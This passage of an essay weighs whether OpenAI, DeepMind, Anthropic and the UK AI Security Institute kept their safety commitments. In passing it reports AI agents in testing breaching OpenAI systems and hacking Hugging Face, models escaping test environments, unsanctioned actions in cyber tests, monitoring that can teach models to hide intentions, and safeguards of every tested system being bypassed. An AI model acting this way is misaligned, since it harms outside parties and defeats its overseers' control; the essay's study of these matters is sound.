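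The most natural of these readings is an even spread, under which OpenAI would have owed only about four of the 20 units by May 2024. So the sources' statement that the team never got near 20 per cent is weaker evidence of a broken promise than it sounds. The refusals are stronger evidence, because a company that intended to deliver the full amount within four years had no obvious reason to keep refusing requests from a team that had used so little of it. One source told Kahn that the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. The team did publish one substantial result, in December 2023, on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions, so it gave no figures of its own.

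### Why people left

Sutskever announced his departure from OpenAI in the middle of May 2024, and Leike, who led the same team, resigned straight afterwards. Leike had joined OpenAI because he thought it was the best place in the world to do alignment research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former AI alignment head slams company's lack of safety priorities*. When he left, he wrote that he had disagreed with its leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had struggled for computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By contrast, Sutskever said in his farewell that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) report in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*.

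Polite farewells from that period should be read with some caution, because OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that he had not known of the clause and that the company had never enforced it. He said he was embarrassed and would have it changed. Kahn's sources asked for anonymity partly because they feared losing their shares. A former employee's silence before the summer of 2024 is therefore weak evidence of what that person thought.

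Others had already left OpenAI, including William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo earlier in 2024, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the company reportedly dismissed for leaking information (Fortune, 2024). In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Kokotajlo said that about sixteen of roughly thirty people working on AGI safety remained by August. This is one former employee's estimate, and he said some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work. He described people "individually giving up" rather than a coordinated walkout, and thought the company was marginalising those who worried most about AGI. If he is right, many of the researchers who left resemble the disabled people's organisations in Athens more than the fishermen of St Brieuc.

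Kokotajlo used the word "betrayal" in reference to a specific plan that he said he and his colleagues had in 2022. Companies would test for long-term dangers and promise in advance how they would respond if a model crossed a dangerous threshold, and governments would then base laws on those promises. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful models. Kokotajlo and Saunders wrote to the bill's sponsor that the company's objections did not seem to be in good faith. OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. A company can support regulation and still oppose a particular bill, so OpenAI's opposition departed more clearly from Kokotajlo's plan than from anything the company had published.

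Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for AGI, left in October 2024 after more than six years. His account is a useful check on the others. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready, and that he did not think its leaders would dispute this. He wanted to be less biased and to publish more freely than the company allowed, although he thought some limits on publication were reasonable and had helped write the company's. He also called OpenAI an exciting place to work, praised its growing investment in safety, and advised most people offered a job there to take it, which suggests he did not think the company had deserted its purpose.

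OpenAI has since continued to dissolve teams responsible for safety or its mission. It moved the Superalignment researchers into its general research division in May 2024 and distributed Brundage's AGI Readiness team among other groups that October. In early 2026 it disbanded its Mission Alignment team, created in September 2024 to promote the company's stated mission among its staff, and transferred the seven members elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". There is a respectable argument that safety researchers may influence the people building the models more by working alongside them than in a separate group. Holmes considered it in 2024 in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, but thought critics had good reason to doubt it. A separate team has a budget and a leader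 who can complain publicly when the budget falls short, as Leike did. After the team is split up, outsiders can no longer tell how much effort the company puts into its work.

### The words in the tax returns

American charities must describe their mission in a tax return every year, and the IRS can use it to judge whether they still deserve their tax exemption. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, extracted OpenAI's wording from each return.

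| Tax year | What OpenAI wrote or changed |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology", free of any need for financial return, and to share its plans openly |
| 2018 | Dropped the sentence about sharing its plans |
| 2020 | Cut "as a whole" from "benefit humanity as a whole" |
| 2021 | Undertook to develop and responsibly deploy safe AI itself, instead of helping the world to build it |
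| 2022 | Added "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Cut everything except the aim of ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |

The last version, which OpenAI filed in November 2025, attracted most of the attention. OpenAI had added the word "safely" only in 2022, although it had written of "safe" AI from the start. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) wrongly states that "safely" appeared in every earlier return. The sentence that survived closely resembles the opening of OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which was immediately followed by a promise to build safe AGI. OpenAI likewise said that it had changed its words and approach to serve the same goal.

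That is a fair answer to the charge that OpenAI suddenly stopped caring about safety in 2025, but a weaker one to Alnoor Ebrahim, the scholar of non-profits who first noticed the deletion. Ebrahim said publicly that it would now be hard to hold the boards to account for safety, because the mission did not mention it. His point has some practical force. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the terms of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring oblige directors to consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. The same edit removed the company's claim that it had no need for a financial return. By then it had investors who expected one, so the new wording was more accurate in that respect.

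### The case for the companies

Both companies would say they are still doing what they set out to do. They argue, first, that researchers can make powerful models safe only by working on powerful models. Experience partly supports this. Goldman notes that people worried about future AGI invented some of the best methods for controlling present chatbots, including ways to stop them writing malware or helping to make biological weapons. After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended emphasizing tests of models under development over theories about later ones. They wanted a tight feedback loop and thought practical understanding would show them how to proceed.

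This is a good argument for giving safety researchers access to the best models, but a much weaker one for selling those models or racing to build the next. It also fits badly with the Superalignment episode. OpenAI had the models and chips that the argument calls for, but according to Kahn's sources, it refused many of the chips to the people who were supposed to use them.

The second defence is gradual release. In *Our principles*, published in April 2026, Altman (2026) wrote that OpenAI had hesitated to release GPT-2, an early language model, and later decided that its fears had been misplaced. The experience led it to a strategy of releasing each new level of AI in turn, which gives society time to understand it and adapt, as a single leap to a very powerful system would not. Altman added that release was not the only safety strategy, that no laboratory could secure a good future alone,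 and that developers might have to solve serious safety problems with governments and rivals before going further. He also promised to be open about when and why the company's principles changed, though he did not mention the Charter.

Gradual release can work only if the steps are small and the danger begins at release. Events in 2026 cast doubt on the second condition. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that during testing, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) breached the company's internal systems and hacked into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Society had no chance to adapt to these agents, because they harmed an outside company while OpenAI was still testing them. Anthropic and Meta also reported that models had escaped from their test environments, and the UK institute recorded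 19 unsanctioned actions during cyber tests, two involving an OpenAI model and the rest Anthropic models.

The companies' third argument is that they now spend and publish more on safety than ever. Brundage's teams at OpenAI started its programme of testing by outside experts and led work on its first system cards, the reports on a model's abilities and dangers that developers release with it. In April 2025, Google DeepMind published a paper of about 145 pages on how it intends to deal with misuse and misalignment in AGI, which it thought could plausibly arrive by 2030. This is far more than either company did in its first years.

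Both companies have sometimes put quick releases ahead of publishing safety reports. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a short safety report some weeks later. That August, about sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking an international commitment it had made the year before. Google maintained that the first release had been experimental. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. The same month, it revised its safety policy so that it could relax some requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI attached conditions to this, but the revised policy still allows for the kind of race that its Charter had warned about.

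The best evidence in the companies' favour on spending comes from 2026, when OpenAI introduced monitoring of its models with a computing overhead of about 20 per cent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If the monitor raises a flag and staff cannot clear it within a set time, the run stops. Anthropic had argued days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, and some journalists remarked that the two companies seemed to have swapped places. OpenAI had also delayed its Astra model. Both the monitoring and the delay cost money, and they suggest that OpenAI has not lost interest in the danger.

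But OpenAI acknowledges that the monitoring has a weakness. Its earlier research had found that the technique does not eliminate all misbehaviour and can teach a model to hide its intentions, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that a model's written reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives. Although OpenAI put substantial resources into monitoring, it reportedly trained Astra in a way that made the model more capable but harder to understand, and therefore harder to monitor. Obsolete's *The AI race was already out of control* describes this as breaking a taboo that AI companies had largely respected. Ryan Greenblatt, one of three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, wrote that it might be the worst single development so far for AI safety.

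### Betrayal, drift or neither

DeepMind's record best fits a role that nobody clearly accepted on behalf of the whole company. Its founders shared the agenda's fear and paid for research on it, and they still do both. They never promised to stay behind the frontier or to hold back a product, and Google promised even less. The pace changed after 2023 because of a rival, ChatGPT, which threatened Google's business. Within five months Google had made its most cautious laboratory the centre of its response, which one could call mission drift by DeepMind. The deletion of 2025 is the exception. Google had publicly accepted a specific limit and then dropped it for the sake of national security and competition, so the employees who had relied on it can fairly speak of betrayal in Callon's sense, although it betrayed a related cause and only indirectly the safety agenda.

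OpenAI accepted the role repeatedly and in writing. In 2026, a federal jury sided with Altman in Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's change of purpose, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict does not settle whether OpenAI kept to that role; the judge had warned the lawyers that the trial was not about the safety risks of AI, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). Most of the company's changes look like drift: the turn to products, the scattering of teams and the shortening of the mission statement happened one at a time over several years, usually with a stated reason, and the safety work never stopped. The Superalignment team is a different case. OpenAI took on a specific task, used a specific resource to recruit researchers for it, refused them much of that resource and closed the team with three of its four years left.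 Judging by Kahn's sources, that was a betrayal, although the loose wording lets OpenAI deny that it broke its word.

OpenAI's reasons for drifting away are harder to identify. Leike blamed products, but the company already faced that commercial temptation when it made its pledge. By then ChatGPT had been a success for more than seven months, and Microsoft had announced a huge new investment in January 2023. Five of Kahn's sources said that the shortage of chips grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman, lost, and stopped coming to work. In their view, he had been the only member of the team with enough standing to win arguments over computing power. A sixth said that the trouble had been there from the beginning. If the five are right, OpenAI's pledge, the largest any company had made to the safety agenda, depended in practice on Sutskever's influence.

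## Anthropic: whether leading the field can serve safety

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in a dispute over safety and set out to build a company whose whole leadership shared their concern. They had also done much to speed up AI. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) recounts that several of them developed scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power, and that the team then led the training of GPT-3.

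Anthropic is the hardest company to judge because competing at the frontier is part of its plan for making AI safer, so its success alone does not count as desertion. But the plan makes sense only if powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it, and if it is better for careful developers to lead than careless ones. It also requires that a leading company can influence other companies' habits, the law and research, and that this influence reduces the danger more than the extra competition increases it.

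### The case for a careful leader

Some of the agenda's oldest supporters deny that anybody has to build such systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book that superhuman AI would kill everyone, whoever built it, and a year later Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, were still appealing for help in preventing it. On their view, the claim that it is "coming anyway" is partly self-fulfilling, because each talented new competitor makes it more likely to come. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), replies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a sizeable number of organisations can build powerful AI, some of them in authoritarian states, so one company's refusal would not stop it. By October 2026, a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, could exploit software flaws nearly as well as Anthropic's Mythos, which Anthropic first had in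 February. This suggests he is right that Anthropic could not have prevented the technology by staying out, but it is weak evidence of how much staying out would have delayed it.

The claim that careful developers should lead rests mostly on the argument, which OpenAI and DeepMind also make, that safety research needs powerful models. Anthropic's *Core views* adds that the gravest dangers may appear only in models close to human ability, and that if future models are very dangerous, the convincing evidence will have to come from large ones. Matuschak objects in *Anthropic* that the company had nothing to say about incentives. He asks why its founders, funders and employees, who would all have enormous reasons to accelerate, would resist. Anthropic did say that its concerns about speed shaped its governance and hiring. It later set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust to help keep the board to its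 mission, but the existence of these safeguards does not show that they work against the incentives.

Care might also not be enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks the company looks very good if the problems are hard but competent people who care can solve them, and that things look grim for everyone if the problems are harder than that. Anthropic said in 2023 that if safety turned out to be close to unsolvable, it would collect the evidence and sound the alarm so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous systems. But a company whose best engineers, revenue and shareholders are committed to building those systems may find that evidence hard to recognise.

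Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take much more interest in it. He calls this a "race to the top". The clearest recent example came on 12 September 2026, when Amodei promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Within hours, Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, as Grech recounts in *Dario Is Right* (2026).

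A leader can also lower standards by the same means. A draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked in October 2026. It would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules, and Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better. He also concedes that a race to the top works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. Anthropic therefore has to weigh the additional influence it gains by leading against the additional speed.

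Nobody has measured either quantity. Amodei acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field". His best defence is that time was worth less in the past. He argues that models in 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their dangers during a pause would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models are worth studying, and he thinks an extra year or two before they reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. This is a fair point about laboratory research but a weaker one about governments, which could have used the earlier years to write laws. His argument also implies that extra speed does more harm now, when Anthropic has taken the lead, than it did in 2023.

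### What Anthropic said about speed

In March 2023, Anthropic said in its *Core views* that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to release Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Yet Anthropic also warned against being so cautious that safety researchers would only ever work with systems far behind the frontier, and it did not promise in *Core views* to stay behind the leading developer.

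Some supporters believed Anthropic had made them that promise in conversation. On 4 March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that its largest version beat its rivals on most of the common tests. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, had reportedly got the impression from talking to Amodei that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a release. Others who had followed the company remembered only an intention to think carefully about timing. Its defenders added that Claude 3 had hardly moved the frontier, since it was barely better than models OpenAI had released up to a year earlier.

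Memories of what Anthropic promised conflict, and neither side wrote down anything that could settle the dispute, so the release of Claude 3 does not establish a betrayal. Still, the supporters' informal backing resembles the easy consent of the fishermen's delegates at St Brieuc. Supporters heard the terms they hoped for, and Anthropic probably benefited from their goodwill.

Any restraint Anthropic once showed has ended. In November 2026 its Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Amodei does not see leading as a lapse, because he thinks the company in front can do more to raise the others' safety standards. It is hard to say how much Anthropic has sped up the field, because rivals might have released equally strong models soon afterwards without its example.

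### The promise to pause

By the time of Claude 3, Anthropic had put safety commitments in writing. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels and required stronger safeguards the more a model could help someone cause a catastrophe. According to PC Gamer, the first version stated that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if Anthropic's models outgrew its ability to meet the safety requirements. One critic in the safety community recalled employees saying, on more than a dozen occasions, that the company had tied itself to the mast. They presented the policy as an explicit commitment, unlike the vaguer talk about the frontier.

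| Version | What Anthropic undertook about pausing |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | To pause training temporarily if its models outgrew its safeguards |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause alone; a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review instead |
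| 3.4, July 2026 | The same framework, after changes to the danger thresholds and the review procedure |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the source of the May 2025 wording, shows that the commitment to hold back was still central nine months before it disappeared. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the February 2026 revision as the most significant so far. Anthropic now separates what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. TIME reported that Anthropic still makes a narrower promise, to delay development if its leaders judge both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. This promise is much easier to keep than the old one because Anthropic's leaders make both judgements.

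Firstpost reports that Anthropic attributed the change to "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Karnofsky's 2023 advice lends Anthropic's position some support, since he thought such commitments should generally not bind companies that could not foresee events. Anthropic also announced the change openly and gave reasons that its old allies could dispute, as one would expect of somebody who had honestly changed their mind.

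The reasons are less convincing. Anthropic made the promise during a race, in a country with almost no regulation of AI, and a promise to stop is useful mainly when rivals are still going. If competition is a good enough reason to withdraw it, the promise never protected anyone in the situation they wanted it for. Anthropic accepted a specific duty, others relied on it, and Anthropic then dropped it because rivals had made it hard to keep. In Callon's sense, that is a defection from this part of its role, even though Anthropic broke no contract and may have been right. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no laboratory's commitments were worth anything.

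### Costly choices and ordinary business

In the same week of February 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to permit every lawful use of Claude. It already allowed most military uses but insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and Anthropic sued. It is hard to see the refusal as a commercial calculation, although it won Anthropic admirers among the public and its own staff. But it is imperfect evidence of fidelity to the safety agenda, because the dispute was mostly about what people may do with AI they control, much like Google's abandoned pledge on weapons, and only partly about keeping control of AI.

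Anthropic's handling of Mythos bears more directly on the agenda. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February and found that they were unusually good at hacking. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software under Project Glasswing. In June it released a Mythos-class model for general use, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. (The American government then briefly forced Anthropic to withdraw it under export controls.) Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, quotes Amodei's estimate that the delay "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

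The danger seems to have been real. Yudkowsky and colleagues credit Mythos with hacking ability on the level of a nation state. The restriction also helped Anthropic commercially, because it made excellent publicity and reduced the risk of the ruinous lawsuits a company would face if its product broke into banks. But a company that cared only about revenue could have started selling sooner with thinner safeguards. These four months are the best evidence on Anthropic's record that it will give up part of a lead for safety, although the restriction limited only customers' access and Anthropic could go on using the model in its own research.

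Amodei listed the delay among nine costly decisions in an exchange with Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI in October 2026. He also cited Anthropic's part in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, which he says the company wanted to be stronger. Rivals sometimes win customers by pointing out how much Anthropic's biological safeguards block. Mowshowitz agrees that the decisions came at substantial cost, but thinks that in several cases other considerations left the company little choice. Anthropic's support for export controls could easily have mixed motives, because controls on chips for China also hold back its Chinese competitors.

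Calvin's list also had nine items. Four were an in-house team designing chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, Claude's leading role in 26 per cent of AI development tasks, and heavy spending on speeding up the company's research. Amodei reasonably called these ordinary business. Any company in first place would do the same, so they cannot show whether Anthropic has kept or left its role. The spending on faster research is the most worrying, because Amodei himself says that AI's growing ability to build its successors could outrun people's ability to control it.

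Anthropic has also published things that embarrass it. In its August 2026 risk report, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that for eleven months the filters meant to stop Claude helping with biological weapons had not covered its contractors' traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts that traffic at about 133 million chats. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company for disclosures it did not have to make. A loyal ally would disclose such a failure, but the failure also shows that Anthropic's strict safeguards for customers did not cover all use of Claude.

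### What METR could and could not confirm

The best outside check on Anthropic's account comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's argument that the danger from its July models was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training, the parts of the argument that depend on Anthropic being careful. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

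If the July models were safe because their abilities were limited, that protection shrinks with every improvement, which is a problem for the claim that a careful leader is a safer one. METR's reviewers relied only on the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. To its credit, Anthropic did not veto or redact the review, though it could have.

METR next examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, this time with much greater access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The accompanying study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), omits most of the evidence that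 METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That fits its 2023 policy of not publishing such research, but a company protecting its trade secrets would do the same, and readers cannot tell from the gaps which reason applied.

Anthropic's own researchers also disagree about the company. According to Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and said neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent and stayed. Someone with that estimate could consistently stay or resign, depending on whether they think Anthropic reduces the risk.

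### The share offering and the November pause

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had already objected that the company calling for restraint was winning the race, preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. In Karpf's view, such a company should not be trusted to set the pace, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. The objection is stronger now that some of the shares belong to members of the public, who never accepted a role in the safety agenda. However, any successful company might sell shares, and Anthropic needs the money to buy enough computing power to stay at the frontier.

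Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November Anthropic amended the prospectus for its share sale to say it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. It based this on its overall progress and on what it expected of future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was not certain of this. The warning deserves some weight because it might have put buyers off. But it also protects the company if shareholders later complain that they weren't told.

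Then, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This voluntary pause came nine months after the company gave up its promise to pause, and it was narrower than the one promised. The old policy covered training as well as release, and in his essay that month Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic had also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 only three weeks earlier, so it had little to lose by pausing.

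### Telling a loyal leader from a defector

Anthropic has abandoned one important commitment and made several expensive choices in the safety agenda's favour. This record does not establish whether it is a defector or an ally, and more acts of the same kind would not settle the matter. Evidence from situations in which loyalty to the agenda conflicts with commercial interest would help.

Its research is one such place. A company can stop selling new models and still use them to build better ones, and Amodei himself sees much of the danger there. If the evaluators working inside Anthropic found that it had also slowed this work, or moved a large and measured share of its computing power from capabilities to safety, it would be hard to argue that its motive was purely commercial. If they found the research running at full speed during the pause, the pause would have restricted customers while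 the race continued. The evaluators would have to be free to publish enough for outsiders to check their findings, and the redactions in METR's November study show that this freedom is not yet assured.

Anthropic could also say in advance what would make it stop training. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control, and that companies do not make standardised claims about it that anyone can cleanly verify. This means a company can nearly always conclude that the risk is acceptable. If Anthropic named a test result beforehand and stopped training when it got that result, it would be doing what it promised in 2023 to do if safety proved close to unsolvable. Changing the test instead would support its critics' case.

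Legislation allows a similar comparison. Amodei now proposes laws that would require outside testing, embedded evaluators and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. Supporting principles in an essay is easy, so the stronger evidence will be whether Anthropic's lobbyists help or seek amendments when a bill that contains them is close to passing and would slow the company down.

The quickest test may come from the pause on releases. A rival will eventually release a model clearly better than Fable 5.2. Anthropic will then have to hold back its next model while customers leave, or release it before the safety work is done and cite the competition, as it did in February.

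## The UK institute: from Safety to Security

Ministers fund the British AI Safety Institute, appoint its leaders and decide what it studies, so politicians could pull it away from its role. The institute sells nothing, so it did not face the commercial competition that might pull Anthropic away from its own. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and promised that its work would not change.

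### The founding promise

Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, announced the institute on 26 October 2023. In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he said it would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. His government had already put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI. A week after the announcement, it made the taskforce permanent as the new institute and kept the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair.

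This promise covered the concerns of both the safety agenda's supporters and researchers in AI ethics, as did the four testing priorities in the UK government's founding paper for the institute. Under societal impacts, the testers would look for biased output, discrimination, invasions of privacy, manipulation and damage to democracy, before and after a model's release. The institute might also build tools to search training data for bias. Under loss of control, it might track whether people could use AI systems to create more powerful ones. The government did not rank the four priorities, and it expected to add to them as the institute grew.

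The paper also stated that "Both AI safety and security are in scope". Security was part of the institute's work from the beginning, so Kyle did not have to invent a new purpose for it in 2025.

### The announcement in Munich

Kyle, a member of the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's in 2024, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the name reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office (the interior ministry), and the institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory to assess frontier models. The institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Freedom of speech had not been one of the four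 priorities, but bias had been part of one.

On the same day, the government published an agreement with Anthropic to explore how its model Claude could improve public services and help scientists. The Sovereign AI unit, another part of Kyle's department, had negotiated it. Kyle presented the package as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy".

Many people saw American influence in the timing. That week Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, where the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety. In *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, Meyer (2025) thought Britain was aligning itself with President Trump. He also wrote that the institute no longer appeared to focus on the danger of AI running out of control. If he was right, the institute had moved away from the work most important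 to the safety agenda.

Hogarth said the focus had been on security "from the start". This is true of much of the institute's work but leaves out a good deal. As Meyer pointed out, the institute had invited grant applications on social questions, such as whether AI might manipulate public opinion or reinforce bias in the emergency services.

### What Kyle told Parliament

Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) explained himself in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons committee on science and technology. The letter is a better guide to the institute's new remit than the press release. It omits his earlier assurance that the work "won't change".

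He confirmed that the institute would not work on bias and said that other programmes in his department were dealing with it. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports people developing remedies for bias, and the department's work on AI assurance, meaning checks that organisations are using AI responsibly. These programmes are evidence that the government still cared about discrimination. But a fund for remedies is a poor substitute for examining the most powerful models before their public release, which the institute could do.

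Most of the letter concerns people who might use AI to do harm. Kyle said he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from, open or closed, although the founding paper had already included both kinds. In his last substantial paragraph, he cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for the possibility that risks would come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. He wrote that nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks, but that the country must not ignore them.

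That paragraph contradicts Meyer's reading, but it is a weak guarantee. Kyle assigned a new team and a partner ministry to crime, but only acknowledged loss of control near the end of a two-page letter, with no team, money or instruction attached. A sceptic could reasonably have taken the acknowledgement for politeness towards Bengio. Still, it gave the institute's researchers a minister's written support for continuing their work.

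### Two different complaints

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of AI on society, objected to the loss of the work on bias. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, said the government had previously committed to tackling these harms through its AI institute, and it was unclear whether anyone else would now do so. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that he cited scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

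Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, welcomed signs that the British institute might investigate the dangers of using AI in defence, where an enemy might extract the sensitive data used to train a model. She feared that superficial testing "under the banner of security" would clear military systems too soon, and did not mention bias. She wanted the testers kept apart from partnerships with industry.

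Birtwistle was right that the government had withdrawn a commitment, and Kyle's reply has become less convincing since. In July 2026 a new Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up Kyle's old department. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* lists the institute as moving to the Cabinet Office, and online safety and misinformation as moving to the culture department. It names no department for the work on AI bias that Kyle had described to Onwurah. Ministers have continued to act on other social harms. In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, listed a ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and said he was working closely with the culture secretary on new harms. As minister for AI, Narayan has a seat at the cabinet table, but these measures are laws and do not replace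 testing models.

Khlaaf's complaint is harder to settle. The agreement with Anthropic was not the institute's, but the institute has its own research agreement with Google DeepMind, whose models it tests. It also relies on companies for access. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records that a government spokesperson told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute had early access because developers respected it. These ties give the institute a reason to be lenient, but its published findings have not been especially so. In December 2025 it reported that it could get round the safeguards of every system it had tested, although its experts now needed several hours to find a general method, compared with minutes for an earlier generation of models. These results concern models in general, so they do not answer Khlaaf's fear about military use.

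### The work before and after

The institute's later publications are the best test of Kyle's claim.

| Testing priority in 2023 | Kyle's decision in February 2025 | Published work since |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Put it first and added a criminal misuse team | Tests of cyber, chemical and biological abilities |
| Societal impacts | Ended the work on bias | Studies of persuasion and of whether chatbots admit to being AI |
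| Safeguards | Made no change | Attempts to break the safeguards of leading models |
| Loss of control | Kept it, near the end of his letter | Tests of autonomous behaviour and research on monitoring |

The AI Safety Institute counted two dozen researchers in an early account of its methods, and by October 2026 Narayan put the number of technical experts at over a hundred. Some of that growth may have come before the renaming, so it shows only that the new name did not lead to a smaller institute.

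Funding is a poorer guide. Sunak's £100 million paid for the whole taskforce, and the best-documented sum since the renaming is a £5 million Challenge Fund, which offered grants of up to £200,000 for research on subjects such as preventing misuse and protecting critical systems, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. These two figures don't show whether the institute's budget rose or fell. The institute also funds outside researchers through its Alignment Project, and the government told the Lords in June 2026 that it supported alignment "in particular". Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call the institute highly effective but advise it not to become a research funder, because it could easily overstretch its technical staff, who are its most valuable asset.

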